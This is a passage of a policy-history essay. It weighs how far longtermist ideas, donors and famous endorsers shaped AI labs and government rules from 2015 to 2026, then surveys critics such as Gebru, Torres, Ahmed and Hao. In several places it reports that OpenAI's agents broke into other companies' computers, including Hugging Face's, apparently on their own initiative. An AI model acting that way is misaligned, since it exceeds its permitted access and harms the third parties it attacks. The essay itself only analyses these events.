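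For 14 days after training a new leading model, Anthropic won't use it to improve the next generation's abilities. Amodei calls this rule experimental, and *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) describes it as a small first step towards a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days from everybody. A company that fears losing the race could sensibly ask for a longer delay than it will adopt alone if the law also binds its rivals. However, Anthropic's rule exempts safety research, and the company decides which research qualifies.

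Outside evaluators have had less access than promised. According to thezvi, Anthropic and OpenAI have both given them some access but have not treated them fully like employees, because the companies have trade secrets to protect.

OpenAI's pauses also put it at a disadvantage. Altman and Brockman wrote in an OpenAI statement on 30 November that the September pause came "at a real competitive cost". Altman had also told Fortune that selling shares to the public would be "ill-advised" while so much was happening with safety, whereas Anthropic raised $81 billion that way in November. But OpenAI's agents had just attacked another company, and any firm in that position might have stopped to fix the problem, if only for fear of lawsuits. Its pause is therefore weaker evidence of conviction than a delay without an incident would be.

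In the same statement, Altman and Brockman proposed limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human ability. Companies would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before passing each threshold, and the thresholds would be based partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of eight is, on average, as uncertain about the next piece of text as if it were choosing among eight equally likely options, so a lower figure is better. According to thezvi, in *AI #196*, OpenAI published its own record and asked others to do the same. Publishing it was a real but modest concession, because it gives rivals some insight. OpenAI wrote that it "would rather never build superintelligence" than give up human control of the future. The charter was similar in spirit, and its most demanding clause lasted about eight years without ever taking effect.

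### Belief, staff and rivals

The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index allows a rough comparison with companies whose leaders don't share these views. Its December 2025 edition gave Anthropic and OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C, and both xAI and Meta a D. None of the eight companies it graded scored above a D for its plans to prevent an existential catastrophe.

xAI and Meta got the same grade, although Musk has warned about AI since 2014 and Zuckerberg called those warnings hysterical. If a founder's beliefs largely decided how his company behaved, xAI should have finished near Anthropic and well above Meta. Meta even said in a February 2025 framework that it would stop developing a system whose catastrophic risks it could not reduce. The index depends heavily on what companies disclose, so a secretive company may be safer than its grade suggests. Its publisher also campaigns for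 limits on AI and took Musk's money in 2015, although xAI's low grade makes favouritism towards him unlikely.

The beliefs of a company's staff may matter more than its founder's. Anthropic recruited heavily from people who already worried about AI. They could resign or complain publicly when the company fell short, and two of its researchers did so shortly before Amodei's September essay. But staff pressure can work in either direction, as it did when OpenAI's employees brought Altman back. Five companies are also too few to separate the effect of Anthropic's staff from that of its customers, many of which are businesses that will pay for reliability.

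Competition could hide sincere beliefs. A founder who would gladly stop if everyone else did and one who would never stop may both keep building while their rivals do. A binding agreement that applied to all of them would distinguish the two, because only the first would sign it rather than look for a way out.

The timing of the September exchange suggests that events prompted it more than philosophy did. Amodei and Altman had known the theoretical case for caution for at least a decade, but they called for a slower pace only after AI agents had broken into other companies' computers. Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, who is not known for an interest in longtermism, backed Amodei's proposals within a day.

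## Have endorsements changed government policy?

Famous admirers of longtermist writing have been asking governments to regulate AI since about 2015, but almost none of their requests have become law. People who worked inside government, or whom donors paid to advise it, had more success. One was Ian Hogarth, a British entrepreneur who recommended *Superintelligence* on his website and later ran the UK government's AI taskforce.

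### Musk's appeals to politicians

In April 2023 Musk wrote that he had used his only one-on-one meeting with President Obama "to encourage AI regulation", not to promote Tesla or SpaceX. *Elon Musk agrees A.I. will hit people 'like an asteroid'* (Mollman, 2023) reports that Obama had dinner with Musk in San Francisco in February 2015, and this may be the meeting he meant. Musk had promised $10 million for AI safety research the month before, so the story is believable. But he told it eight years later, and there seems to be no other account of the conversation.

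The administration set out its position in the National Science and Technology Council's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016). The council described the fear that superintelligent machines might escape human control as an old theme of science fiction that "some influential industry leaders", presumably including Musk, had recently highlighted. It concluded that such concerns "should have little impact on current policy", in a passage that Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) reprinted in *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016). The council thought the government could best prepare for distant risks by dealing with present ones, such as security and privacy, and by funding research.

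Musk next took his concerns to the states. On 15 July 2017 he told the National Governors Association that AI was "the greatest risk we face as a civilization" and called for government oversight, as Morris (2017) reported in *Elon Musk Says Artificial Intelligence Is the ‘Greatest Risk We Face’*. But the Associated Press reported that he first asked some governors to lift the laws that stop Tesla selling cars directly to customers. Direct sales also came up in his private meetings with the governors of Louisiana, Rhode Island and Connecticut, according to CBS News' *Elon Musk Talks Cars And Humanity's Fate With Governors*.

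Musk's speech doesn't seem to have left much of an impression. Years later, a former governor of South Dakota recalled only that Musk had been worried about AI, according to NBC News' *Elon Musk's first foray into high-level politics looked very different*. The association's former director didn't remember the speech. California passed its first law on the safety of the most advanced AI models eight years after the speech.

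The Future of Life Institute's open letter of March 2023 got much more attention. It asked AI labs to pause for six months and governments to impose a moratorium if the labs refused. Hundreds of technology experts signed it, including Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. The letter warned of misinformation and lost jobs as well as loss of control over civilisation, so people could sign it without having any view about future generations. No government imposed a moratorium, and the leading labs went on to train more powerful models.

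The letter may still have encouraged politicians to discuss the danger. Within weeks, Senate majority leader Chuck Schumer was laying the groundwork for AI legislation, and Musk welcomed the news. But OpenAI had released GPT-4 the same month as the letter, and millions of people were already using ChatGPT, so Schumer had an obvious reason to act even without the letter.

In September 2023 Schumer invited Musk, Gates, Zuckerberg and other executives to a closed forum at the Senate. Musk and Gates, two of the best-known people to have recommended *Superintelligence*, were now advising the senators who wanted to write AI rules. Fortune (2023) reported that Musk thought the meeting might one day be seen as historic for civilisation. Three years later, Congress had still not passed a law broadly regulating AI, according to KUNR's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar*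 (2026).

### The California bill

Musk's support for California's SB 1047 is a better test of his influence, because he asked legislators to pass a particular bill just before they voted. State senator Scott Wiener introduced the bill in February 2024. It would have required companies that spent more than $100 million training a model to write and follow a safety plan, and would have let the state's attorney general sue those that broke the rules.

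On 26 August Musk posted that it was "a tough call", but that California should probably pass the bill. He cited the "risk to the public" and said that for over 20 years he had supported regulating AI like any other potentially risky product (Fortune, 2024). This is an ordinary argument for consumer protection and doesn't depend on longtermism. If he had held that view since about 2004, he can't have got it from *Superintelligence*, which came out ten years later.

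The bill would probably have applied to xAI, which makes Musk's support more credible than praise for a book. It would also have applied to OpenAI, which he was suing at the time.

The state Senate had passed the bill by 32 votes to 1 in May, three months before Musk's post. Two days after the post, the Assembly passed it by 48 to 16. Bustamante reports, in a note for the European Audiovisual Observatory, that the Senate then approved the amended version by 30 to 9. Opposition in the Senate had grown, even though Wiener had followed industry advice and removed a proposed new regulator. These figures give no sign that Musk won any votes.

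Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. He objected that it covered only the largest models and ignored how risky their uses were. Meta, OpenAI and the Democratic congresswoman Nancy Pelosi had opposed it, and its supporters included the Center for AI Safety and prominent researchers, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). Overriding the veto would have required a two-thirds vote in both houses. In the Assembly, that meant 54 votes, six more than the bill had received.

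Fortune (2024) reported Wiener's complaint that the veto of SB 1047 left the companies with "no binding restrictions from U.S. policymakers". Exactly a year later, Newsom signed SB 53, a milder bill by Wiener that requires the largest developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. It drew on work by an expert panel that Newsom set up after the veto. SB 1047 probably helped by putting the subject on the legislature's agenda, but Musk had not written that bill, and nothing suggests that his post supporting it had a lasting effect.

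### Britain: from book notes to a government institute

Ian Hogarth co-founded the concert-finding service Songkick and then invested in AI start-ups. After finishing *Superintelligence*, he posted *My notes on Superintelligence by Bostrom* for friends, calling the book "very stimulating" and recommending it.

Bostrom discusses a cautious way to build superintelligence, in which machines known to be safe develop slightly smarter ones and test their values before going further. In his notes, Hogarth called it "terrifying" that a company or country in a race would probably skip such tests.

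In April 2023 Ian Hogarth published an essay in the Financial Times called "We must slow down the race to God-like AI". He argued that a few companies were racing towards a dangerous technology with too little oversight. In June the British government appointed him to chair its new AI taskforce, which had a budget of £100 million.

Bostrom's book may well have influenced the essay, since both are about the danger of a race. But Hogarth had also spent years investing in AI companies and talking to the people who ran them. His undated notes don't show what he thought before he read the book.

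The government announced the taskforce in April and an international summit on AI safety on 7 June. It appointed Hogarth to chair the taskforce 11 days later, so his role as chair can't have led to either decision. He had more influence over what the taskforce did. The government had first described it largely as a way to build British expertise and encourage the safe use of AI. Under Hogarth it concentrated on testing the most advanced models for dangerous abilities, and in September it became the Frontier AI Taskforce.

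The summit took place at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that advanced AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Several companies agreed to let governments test their models. Prime minister Rishi Sunak then interviewed Musk on stage, which brought publicity, but governments had already agreed the declaration.

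The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute that month. In February 2025 a Labour government renamed it the AI Security Institute and put more emphasis on crime and national security. It isn't a regulator and can't block the release of a model. Labour's decision to keep it suggests that ministers who had not appointed Hogarth also found it useful.

Much of this might have happened without longtermists' involvement. ChatGPT had already drawn wide attention to AI. In May 2023 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, left Google and warned about the technology's dangers. Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic that month, shortly before hundreds of researchers and executives signed a statement comparing the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war. Sunak also wanted Britain to lead in some field after Brexit, and DeepMind was based in London.

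Longtermists probably had more influence on who worked on AI policy. Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (2023) claimed that researchers affiliated with effective altruism had come to "largely dominate" British efforts to regulate advanced AI. The government had few other places to recruit, since the field was still small and many people in it had come through effective altruism.

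### Paid fellows in Washington

Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in the US Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. The money went through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that Open Philanthropy had effectively created in 2022. The first group of fellows cost nearly $3 million.

Schumer's three main allies on AI legislation, Senators Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who was planning a licensing system for advanced AI, had a fellow who came directly from OpenAI. Other fellows worked at the departments of Defense, Homeland Security and State. A 1970 law allows nonprofits to pay for such staff.

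Critics saw a conflict of interest because Open Philanthropy had funded OpenAI and Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight said fellows should not draft laws on subjects in which their backers have an interest. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, worried that attention to extinction would distract Congress from bias, misinformation and threats to privacy.

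Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, replied that the programme did not pursue particular policies, screen applicants for their beliefs about AI or send fellows to particular offices. Open Philanthropy's spokesman, Mike Levine, said it had no active role in choosing, training or placing fellows. However, Politico found a 2022 Open Philanthropy document saying that the fellowship would consider people who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks, but also that it valued ideological diversity. Moskovitz promised to put any profit from Anthropic back into philanthropy.

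The Senate offices also played down the fellows' role. Heinrich's spokesperson said his fellow always worked under senior staff, and Young's said his had "limited involvement" in AI policy. An aide on the Commerce Committee said its fellow had mostly worked on a law about computer chips. The offices had a reason to say this, since senators would not want voters to think that a billionaire's employee writes their bills. But Open Philanthropy stated on its website that fellows would be involved in "drafting legislation", and at least two fellows attended Schumer's forum.

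The fellows didn't get Congress to pass a licensing law or any other broad AI law. They may have changed the details of bills or what senators asked at hearings, though such influence would be much harder to trace.

### RAND and the 2023 executive order

Open Philanthropy gave the think tank RAND $5.5 million in April 2023 to study risks from advanced AI, and $10 million in May for biosecurity. RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, was a leading figure among effective altruists and had worked on technology policy in Biden's White House. That September he became a trustee of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. RAND called him "financially disinterested" in Anthropic.

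On 19 April Jeff Alstott, a RAND scientist who had worked with Matheny at the White House, emailed a detailed licensing proposal to several people at a network of policy groups. He said he had shared it with about 40 congressional staffers from both parties, and asked the recipients to keep it off the public internet. RAND told Politico that the draft wasn't final, and that RAND's rules prevented any funder from influencing its conclusions. Alstott later testified to a Senate panel. Senator Mitt Romney said testimony from Alstott and others had "underscored the fright that exists in my soul".

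President Biden signed an executive order on AI on 30 October 2023. The order required companies training a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations to notify the government and share the results of their safety tests. No known model had used that many operations at the time. In December 2023, Politico reported that RAND had played a key role in drafting the order, including these reporting rules. Politico cited an AI researcher who knew about the drafting and a recording of an internal RAND meeting.

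A recording made at the time is much better evidence than a founder's memory, so RAND probably did influence the order. It is less clear that Open Philanthropy's money was responsible for that influence. Matheny and Alstott had both worked in the White House before RAND received the 2023 grants, so they already had contacts there. Alstott was also circulating a detailed proposal in the same month as the first grant, which suggests he had started work before the money arrived. The grants may have let RAND do more of this work, but probably weren't the source of either man's opinions.

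The order also bears on a dispute about who benefits from such rules. Levine argued that rules for the most powerful models would burden rich companies and leave start-ups alone. Raji replied that only a few companies could comply with a licensing system, so it would entrench them. The order's high threshold supported Levine's point, because no small company came near it. But a licensing requirement would be a bigger obstacle than a reporting requirement, and a newcomer would face it just as it was about to catch up. The companies also disagreed about licensing. Altman had asked Congress for it, while the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark opposed it because it "looks like picking winners".

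### Why a draft counts for more than praise

A senator who wants a law on dangerous AI has to decide which models it covers, who tests them and what happens if one fails, but few senators have the time or training to work this out. Whoever writes the first draft makes many of these decisions, and everyone else then argues about that text. If the draft covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, an opponent has to explain why another number would be better.

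Musk's post about SB 1047 could only add support to a bill that others had written. In the experiment on local politicians, learning that chief executives supported a policy did not change the politicians' views. An adviser helping a politician do what he already wants has an easier job than an outsider trying to change his mind.

Congress is also short of technical staff, as both supporters and critics of Horizon told Politico. A fellow who understands AI can be useful to an office from the first day, and stays after news coverage has faded. But TechCongress and the American Association for the Advancement of Science fund similar posts, so an office without a Horizon fellow might have found someone else, perhaps with different concerns about AI.

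The fellows and RAND are evidence that longtermist money can influence policy, but not that endorsements can. Open Philanthropy didn't need a celebrity's endorsement for either. Moskovitz and Tuna aren't known for praising longtermist books, and none of the senators' offices told Politico that Musk's or Gates's recommendations had led them to take a fellow.

### Trump, Sacks and the elections of 2026

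Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. According to AFP (2026), the order had relied heavily on voluntary commitments, despite its requirement to share test results. In their 2024 platform, Republicans had promised to repeal it, saying that it hindered innovation and imposed left-wing ideas. Musk was then one of Trump's closest allies and was about to run his cost-cutting programme, so the repeal is some evidence that Musk's warnings about AI did not have much influence on Trump.

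That November David Sacks, the investor who was then Trump's AI adviser, blamed public distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex". He said effective altruist billionaires had spent $1 billion on propaganda, according to *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025). The figure came from the researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who had traced the funding of hundreds of groups to a few donors, including Moskovitz, Tallinn, Buterin and Bankman-Fried. Sacks also cited a poll in which 83 per cent of people in China, but only 39 per cent of Americans, thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms.

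The $1 billion figure is plausible, given what these donors are known to have spent, but much of that money paid for technical research. The poll doesn't show that propaganda caused the difference between China and America, since the countries differ in many other ways. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, pointed out that most people worry about cheating, bias and jobs, which are not the dangers these billionaires talk about. If their money had shaped public opinion, fear of extinction should have been more common. Open Philanthropy replied that it supported "thoughtful nonpartisan work" on AI's risks and saw enormous potential in the technology.

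Sacks has since stepped down as AI adviser. In September 2026 he backed Altman and Amodei's warnings and the idea of a slowdown, telling technology leaders to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission", KUNR reported.

States continued to regulate AI while the federal government did not. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed ban on state AI laws. California then enacted SB 53 in September, and New York enacted a law on advanced models in December. Colorado's 2024 law dealt mainly with discrimination by automated systems, a concern that critics of longtermism tend to prioritize.

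The dispute then moved to the 2026 midterm elections. Public First, which Amodei and other AI safety advocates fund, spent more than $63 million in support of stricter rules. Leading the Future, whose backers include Marc Andreessen and OpenAI's Greg Brockman, spent at least $54 million to oppose such rules. According to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, 10 of Public First's 17 candidates for Congress won, compared with 41 of Leading the Future's 48, two of whose races were still undecided.

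Those win rates, 59 and 85 per cent, are a poor measure of influence, because Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats. Its biggest success was in a New York primary in June, where it spent $8 million against Alex Bores, who had written the state's AI law. Public First spent $15 million supporting Bores, nearly a quarter of its total, but he lost. In November, a Senate candidate on whom Leading the Future had spent more than $4.1 million lost in heavily Republican South Carolina. Stan (2026) reported in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that most Republicans backed by AI political funds lost.

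Wiener and Manny Rutinel, one of the legislators behind Colorado's law, both won seats in the House with Public First's help. But their position on AI was also popular. In an exit poll, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good, and 43 cities voted to restrict data centres. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reported that the AI funds changed tactics because of a bipartisan backlash. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reported that both funds had largely stopped supporting candidates directly in most general-election races.

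Musk spent over $445 million, far more than either fund and more than 30 times his known gifts to the Future of Life Institute. About $224 million of it supported Republicans in Texas. He still says that AI could be extremely dangerous, but most of his money helped the Republican Party, whose president had revoked the main federal rule on AI.

### Did billionaires make the ideas easier to dismiss?

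Opponents have found it easy to attack longtermism for its association with rich admirers. In 2016 the White House mentioned "influential industry leaders" alongside science fiction, then set their fears aside. Critics quoted by Politico in 2023 said that longtermist donors were helping big AI companies, while Sacks said in 2025 that they were turning the public against AI. These accusations conflict, because rules that protect the leading companies from competition are hard to describe as a plot against the industry. Both rely on the fact that a few very rich people paid for much of the work.

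Secrecy made this worse, because a fellow whom Open Philanthropy had named and paid openly would have been less newsworthy. David Skaggs, a former congressman who had chaired the board of the House's ethics office, told Politico that there should be "full disclosure" of where the fellows came from.

It is harder to find a decision that went against longtermists because of their association with the billionaires. Trump's party objected to Biden's order as an obstacle to innovation, and Newsom objected to SB 1047's design. Sacks made his attack ten months after Trump revoked the order. The association may have lost longtermists some allies among researchers such as Raji, who might otherwise have joined them in supporting stricter rules.

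By 2026 hostility to billionaires could help the case for regulation, since voters didn't have to trust Musk or Altman to conclude that somebody should supervise them. After winning re-election, Jon Ossoff, a Democratic senator from Georgia, used the executives' warnings against them: "Tech titans build bunkers while warning the artificial intelligence they're creating risks human extinction."

After the Bores race, OpenAI employees objected so strongly to Leading the Future that Brockman cancelled a planned second donation of $25 million, according to NDTV Profit.

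### The White House accord

Trump moved some way towards oversight in 2026, though industry limited how far he went. Newsday reported that he was due to sign an order on 21 May with executives present, but cancelled because he didn't want to endanger America's lead over China. On 2 June he signed a softer version, which asks companies to give the government early access to their models for a voluntary review. It cut the review period from 90 days to 30, which Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026) described as a victory for the industry. The framework behind the order was still confidential in September, when ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked Trump to publish it.

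In July OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and on 12 September Amodei called for a slower pace. On 29 September Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to monitor their models, have an internal team check the controls, bring in an outside auditor and report the results to a board committee. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that the accord has no legal force, although it says that "it may make sense to codify these steps" later.

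The text clearly reflects the incidents. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* reports that the controls should stop AI systems from hacking or entering other computers unintentionally. After the attack on Hugging Face, even a government with no interest in the far future would have had reason to ask for this.

The accord is voluntary because that suits the industry. Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them. Five weeks before an election, the companies could tell worried voters that they had accepted supervision, but they did not risk a fine.

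The list of signatories doesn't suggest that belief in longtermism affected who signed. Musk and Amodei signed, but so did Zuckerberg, who had called Musk's fears hysterical, and Brockman, who had funded the campaign against AI rules. Microsoft's Satya Nadella had backed Amodei's call for a slowdown and attended the meeting, but did not sign.

Bostrom's vocabulary reached the White House, in a way, when Trump ordered agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". He explained that "the other word is a fake word", according to Hindustan Times' *Self-policing, internal checks*. He seems to have wanted a more flattering name for the technology, whereas Bostrom used the word for machines that people might be unable to control.

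Trump's choice of adviser supports the same conclusion. On 4 October he put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force. Clayton had already rejected a pause, and now said that "the risk of not being first is high" (AFP, *Trump names national intelligence chief*, 2026). The force has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities (Financial Express, *Who is Jay Clayton?*, 2026), so its report should arrive around the start of February 2027.

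The accord now has deadlines. At a meeting on 3 December, the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the year and to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Missing a deadline carries no legal penalty. Democrats won the House in November and many of them want binding rules, but a bill would need 60 votes in the Senate and Trump's signature.

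The last column of the table rates the evidence that the people named in each row changed what the government did.

| Episode | Route | What they sought | What happened | Evidence of influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Musk and Obama, about 2015 | Private talk | AI regulation | The White House set superintelligence aside in 2016 | Very weak |
| Musk and the governors, 2017 | Speech | Government oversight | No known response | Very weak |
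| Pause letter, 2023 | Public signatures | A pause of at least six months | No moratorium, but more debate | Weak |
| Hogarth in Britain, 2023 | Government post | A slower race and safety testing | A testing institute that still exists | Moderate for its direction, weak for its creation |
| Horizon fellows, from 2022 | Paid staff | Technical help for officials; critics say attention to extreme risks | No broad federal law | Moderate for access, weak for results |
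| RAND and Biden's order, 2023 | Expert drafting | Reporting rules for powerful models | Adopted in 2023, revoked in 2025 | Fairly strong for RAND, weaker for its funder |
| Musk and SB 1047, 2024 | Public post | Passage of the bill | Passed, then vetoed | Very weak |
| Public First, 2026 | Election spending | Legislators who favour stricter rules | Ten of 17 candidates won | Moderate at most, since voters already agreed |
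| White House accord, 2026 | Executives' warnings and talks with Trump | Amodei wanted outside evaluators and a slower pace | Voluntary audits, no slowdown | Weak for longtermism, strong for incidents and industry interest |

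## How do scholars, journalists and longtermists judge the influence?

Most people who have studied the matter think longtermist ideas have influenced the AI industry, but they disagree about how. Some critics think the ideas gave founders their goals. Others think a community and its donors mattered more than anyone's beliefs, or that founders used the ideas to justify what they already wanted to do. Longtermists disagree about how much credit or blame to accept.

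### Torres, Gebru and the "TESCREAL" bundle

Émile Torres, the former longtermist who wrote Salon's essay on Musk, is one of the movement's most persistent critics. In a 2021 essay for the magazine Aeon, Torres argued that longtermism is dangerous because almost any harm to people alive now can seem excusable for the sake of a large enough future.

Torres later wrote the paper "The TESCREAL Bundle" (2024) with Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR). According to DAIR's *TESCREAL*, the letters stand for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalist ideology, effective altruism and longtermism. Transhumanists want to use technology to overcome biological limits such as ageing, and extropians were an early, very optimistic branch of that movement. Singularitarians expect machines to improve themselves until they far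 surpass people. Cosmists want minds to spread through the universe. The rationalists here are the writers and readers around LessWrong.

According to DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle*, Gebru and Torres argue that these overlapping movements supply much of the motive for building AGI, and that their values go back to Anglo-American eugenics. *Whose Safety?* (2026), which builds on their work, links eugenics to AGI through the idea of intelligence. It argues that the movements inherited the eugenicists' idea of IQ, and that most of their members dream of a machine more intelligent than any human. It also argues that members expect either utopia or apocalypse, so fear of AI makes them want to build it first.

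The best evidence for the thesis comes from people who wanted AGI before it was profitable. Ben Goertzel, who helped establish the term "AGI" with a 2007 book, predicted in his *Cosmist Manifesto* (2010) that people would upload their minds and "spread to the stars". DeepMind's founders met Thiel, its early investor, through people with similar hopes, and the company's early funding is hard to explain without them. The connection with eugenics also has some basis in the books, since Bostrom discusses selecting embryos for intelligence in *Superintelligence*.

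But the seven movements don't recommend the same actions. Yudkowsky wants to stop the development of superintelligence, Altman is building it, and Andreessen, who has much in common with the transhumanists, treats existential risk as a slogan of his enemies. If the thesis can explain both racing to build superintelligence and trying to stop it, it doesn't help much in predicting what any particular founder will do. Its defenders can reply that it is about the ideologies behind the race, not every individual. Globaia, which summarises the paper, notes that many people working on AI don't know how close they are to these movements.

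That reply makes it harder to show that the ideas caused anything, because shared vocabulary must then serve as the main evidence. The value of such evidence depends on how many other people use the same words. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 90 per cent of the founders whom these movements had influenced used the term "AGI" in 2010, as did 5 per cent of the rest. Someone who saw a 25 per cent chance that the movements had influenced a particular founder should raise it to about 86 per cent after hearing him use the term. If 80 per cent of the uninfluenced founders use the term today, hearing it should raise the chance only to about 27 per cent.

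Gebru and Torres's thesis is much more convincing about how the quest for AGI began than about why it continues. Zuckerberg, for example, dismissed Musk's fears, yet in 2025 Meta named its main AI group Meta Superintelligence Labs. Gebru and Torres could argue, perhaps rightly, that he is pursuing a goal that others set for the industry, but he has an obvious commercial reason to pursue it now.

### Ahmed and colleagues on the AI safety community

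Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues (2024), in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, studied the AI safety community as a group that produces knowledge and recruits people to share it. They examined its online forums and career advice, forecasts of AI progress, research papers, and prize competitions. Ahmed said in *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*, an episode of the Overthink podcast, that they began in 2022 and looked for people in the field partly by checking who had received money from Bankman-Fried's Future Fund. She later began interviewing members of the community and presented early findings in a talk at UC Santa Cruz (2025).

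The paper opens with an imaginary student who joins a university group, reads *Superintelligence* and finds forums on the future of AI. The student decides to work on AI risk, takes a job building language models at a technology company, and reads the forums' research papers in the evenings. The book appears early, but the group, the forums and the job keep the student involved.

Ahmed found much the same pattern in real life. New members tended to read *Superintelligence*, *The Precipice* and MacAskill's books. They could then use 80,000 Hours, a careers website popular with effective altruists, to look for jobs at OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft or the British government. She described most of her interviewees as "very earnest", but not all were effective altruists or longtermists. Some seem mainly to have wanted a community where they could discuss these subjects without stigma. The money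 and the friendships can therefore bring people into the field even if they don't accept the moral theory.

Ahmed also thinks donors influence what the public hears. In UCLA DataX's *7 Questions With Shazeda Ahmed*, she said that philanthropic money pays for journalism fellows in major newsrooms, and that about a fifth of the people on TIME's recent lists of the most influential people in AI come from AI safety. Readers may wrongly conclude that these people represent a consensus. That share is hard to interpret, however, because some scientists who warn about AI were famous long before they did so.

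Research papers also show signs of a separate community. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) studied co-authorship in 6,442 papers from 12 major conferences between 2020 and 2025. They sorted the papers into "safety", which includes research on loss of control, and "ethics", which includes research on bias and accountability. They found that 83.1 per cent of collaborations stayed within one field, and that about 5 per cent of the papers accounted for more than 85 per cent of the connections between the two.

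Roytburg and Miller's figures don't show that longtermism caused the split. They sorted papers mostly by keywords and counted work on ordinary technical reliability as safety, so many of the "safety" authors may have no interest in the far future. By the same keywords, 51 per cent of the authors with at least two papers had touched on both subjects. Researchers also tend to work with people who have similar training, which would produce some separation even without donors' influence.

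Ahmed and colleagues provide good evidence about how the community recruits and keeps people. Their method can't show how much the community has changed AI, and a study that starts with a list of grant recipients will find that grants are important. Their account also needs to include the funders' beliefs. Tallinn created his fund because Yudkowsky's warnings persuaded him, not because anyone paid him to worry. Networks and money probably explain recruits' careers better than they explain funders' decisions.

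### Hao, Becker and "deep hype"

The journalist Karen Hao compares AI companies to colonial empires in *Empire of AI* (2025), a history of OpenAI. She argues that OpenAI's promise to benefit all of humanity attracts talented people, helps it raise money and overcome objections, and is vague enough for the company to reinterpret whenever its plans change. At different times, OpenAI has said it could best fulfil this mission as a nonprofit, as a company with capped profits, and as a company with uncapped profits.

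In *More Everything Forever* (2025), Adam Becker, a science journalist with a doctorate in astrophysics, examines technology billionaires' hopes for superintelligence, space settlement and eternal life. He thinks much of the science is wrong, and says, for example, that Mars would be a worse place to live than Earth was just after the asteroid that killed the dinosaurs hit. He argues that the hopes persist because they reduce every problem to one that technology can solve, make the pursuit of growth look virtuous, and promise an escape from death.

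*Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) explains how such promises could attract money for many years. Investors soon find out if a promised better insulin device doesn't work, but a promise to transform civilisation at some unspecified time is nearly impossible to check. Belsunces Gonçalves calls this "deep hype". Warnings of extinction also help attract money, because they make the technology look immensely powerful and its builders look like guardians of humanity. The paper cites OpenAI's April 2025 funding round of up to $40 billion, whose stated aim was to advance AGI research, although AGI had no agreed definition.

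Two studies of executives' language support parts of this argument. *The Compulsory Imaginary* (2026) analyses an essay in which Altman presents history as a sequence of ages leading to the "Intelligence Age". This makes AGI look like the next stage of history, although it is the result of decisions that investors and companies could have made differently. *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* (2025) observes that longtermism can lead people either to criticise the pursuit of AGI or to present it as necessary for humanity's future. A founder could therefore use longtermism to justify pursuing AGI and ignore the criticism it also supports.

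The "deep hype" paper has serious weaknesses. It tests no causal claim, and it assumes that AGI isn't technically feasible, which has become harder to defend since OpenAI's agents attacked another company on their own initiative. It also misdates the Future of Life Institute's pause letter, placing it six days after Altman's Senate testimony of 16 May 2023, when it came out nearly eight weeks before. Belsunces Gonçalves treats longtermism as a kind of hostility to democratic regulation and lists Buterin among the sceptics of regulation, although Buterin's gift pays for much of the institute's campaign for limits on AI.

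The founders' private emails are a better test of whether they were sincere about the danger of AI. Altman and Brockman both wrote about the danger in these emails, and they should have had little reason to do so among themselves if such talk were only a way to impress investors and the public. Hao also met people at OpenAI whose voices shook when they talked about AGI.

Those who think the ideas are a justification can reply that people often sincerely believe what suits them. Someone who wants to build AGI may find it easy to believe that he is the safest person to do it. This explanation seems to fit OpenAI and Anthropic fairly well, since both made some sacrifices for safety but dropped the promises that might have required the largest ones. It also means that even if we could establish a founder's sincerity, that wouldn't prove the ideas had changed his plans.

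### How longtermists judge themselves

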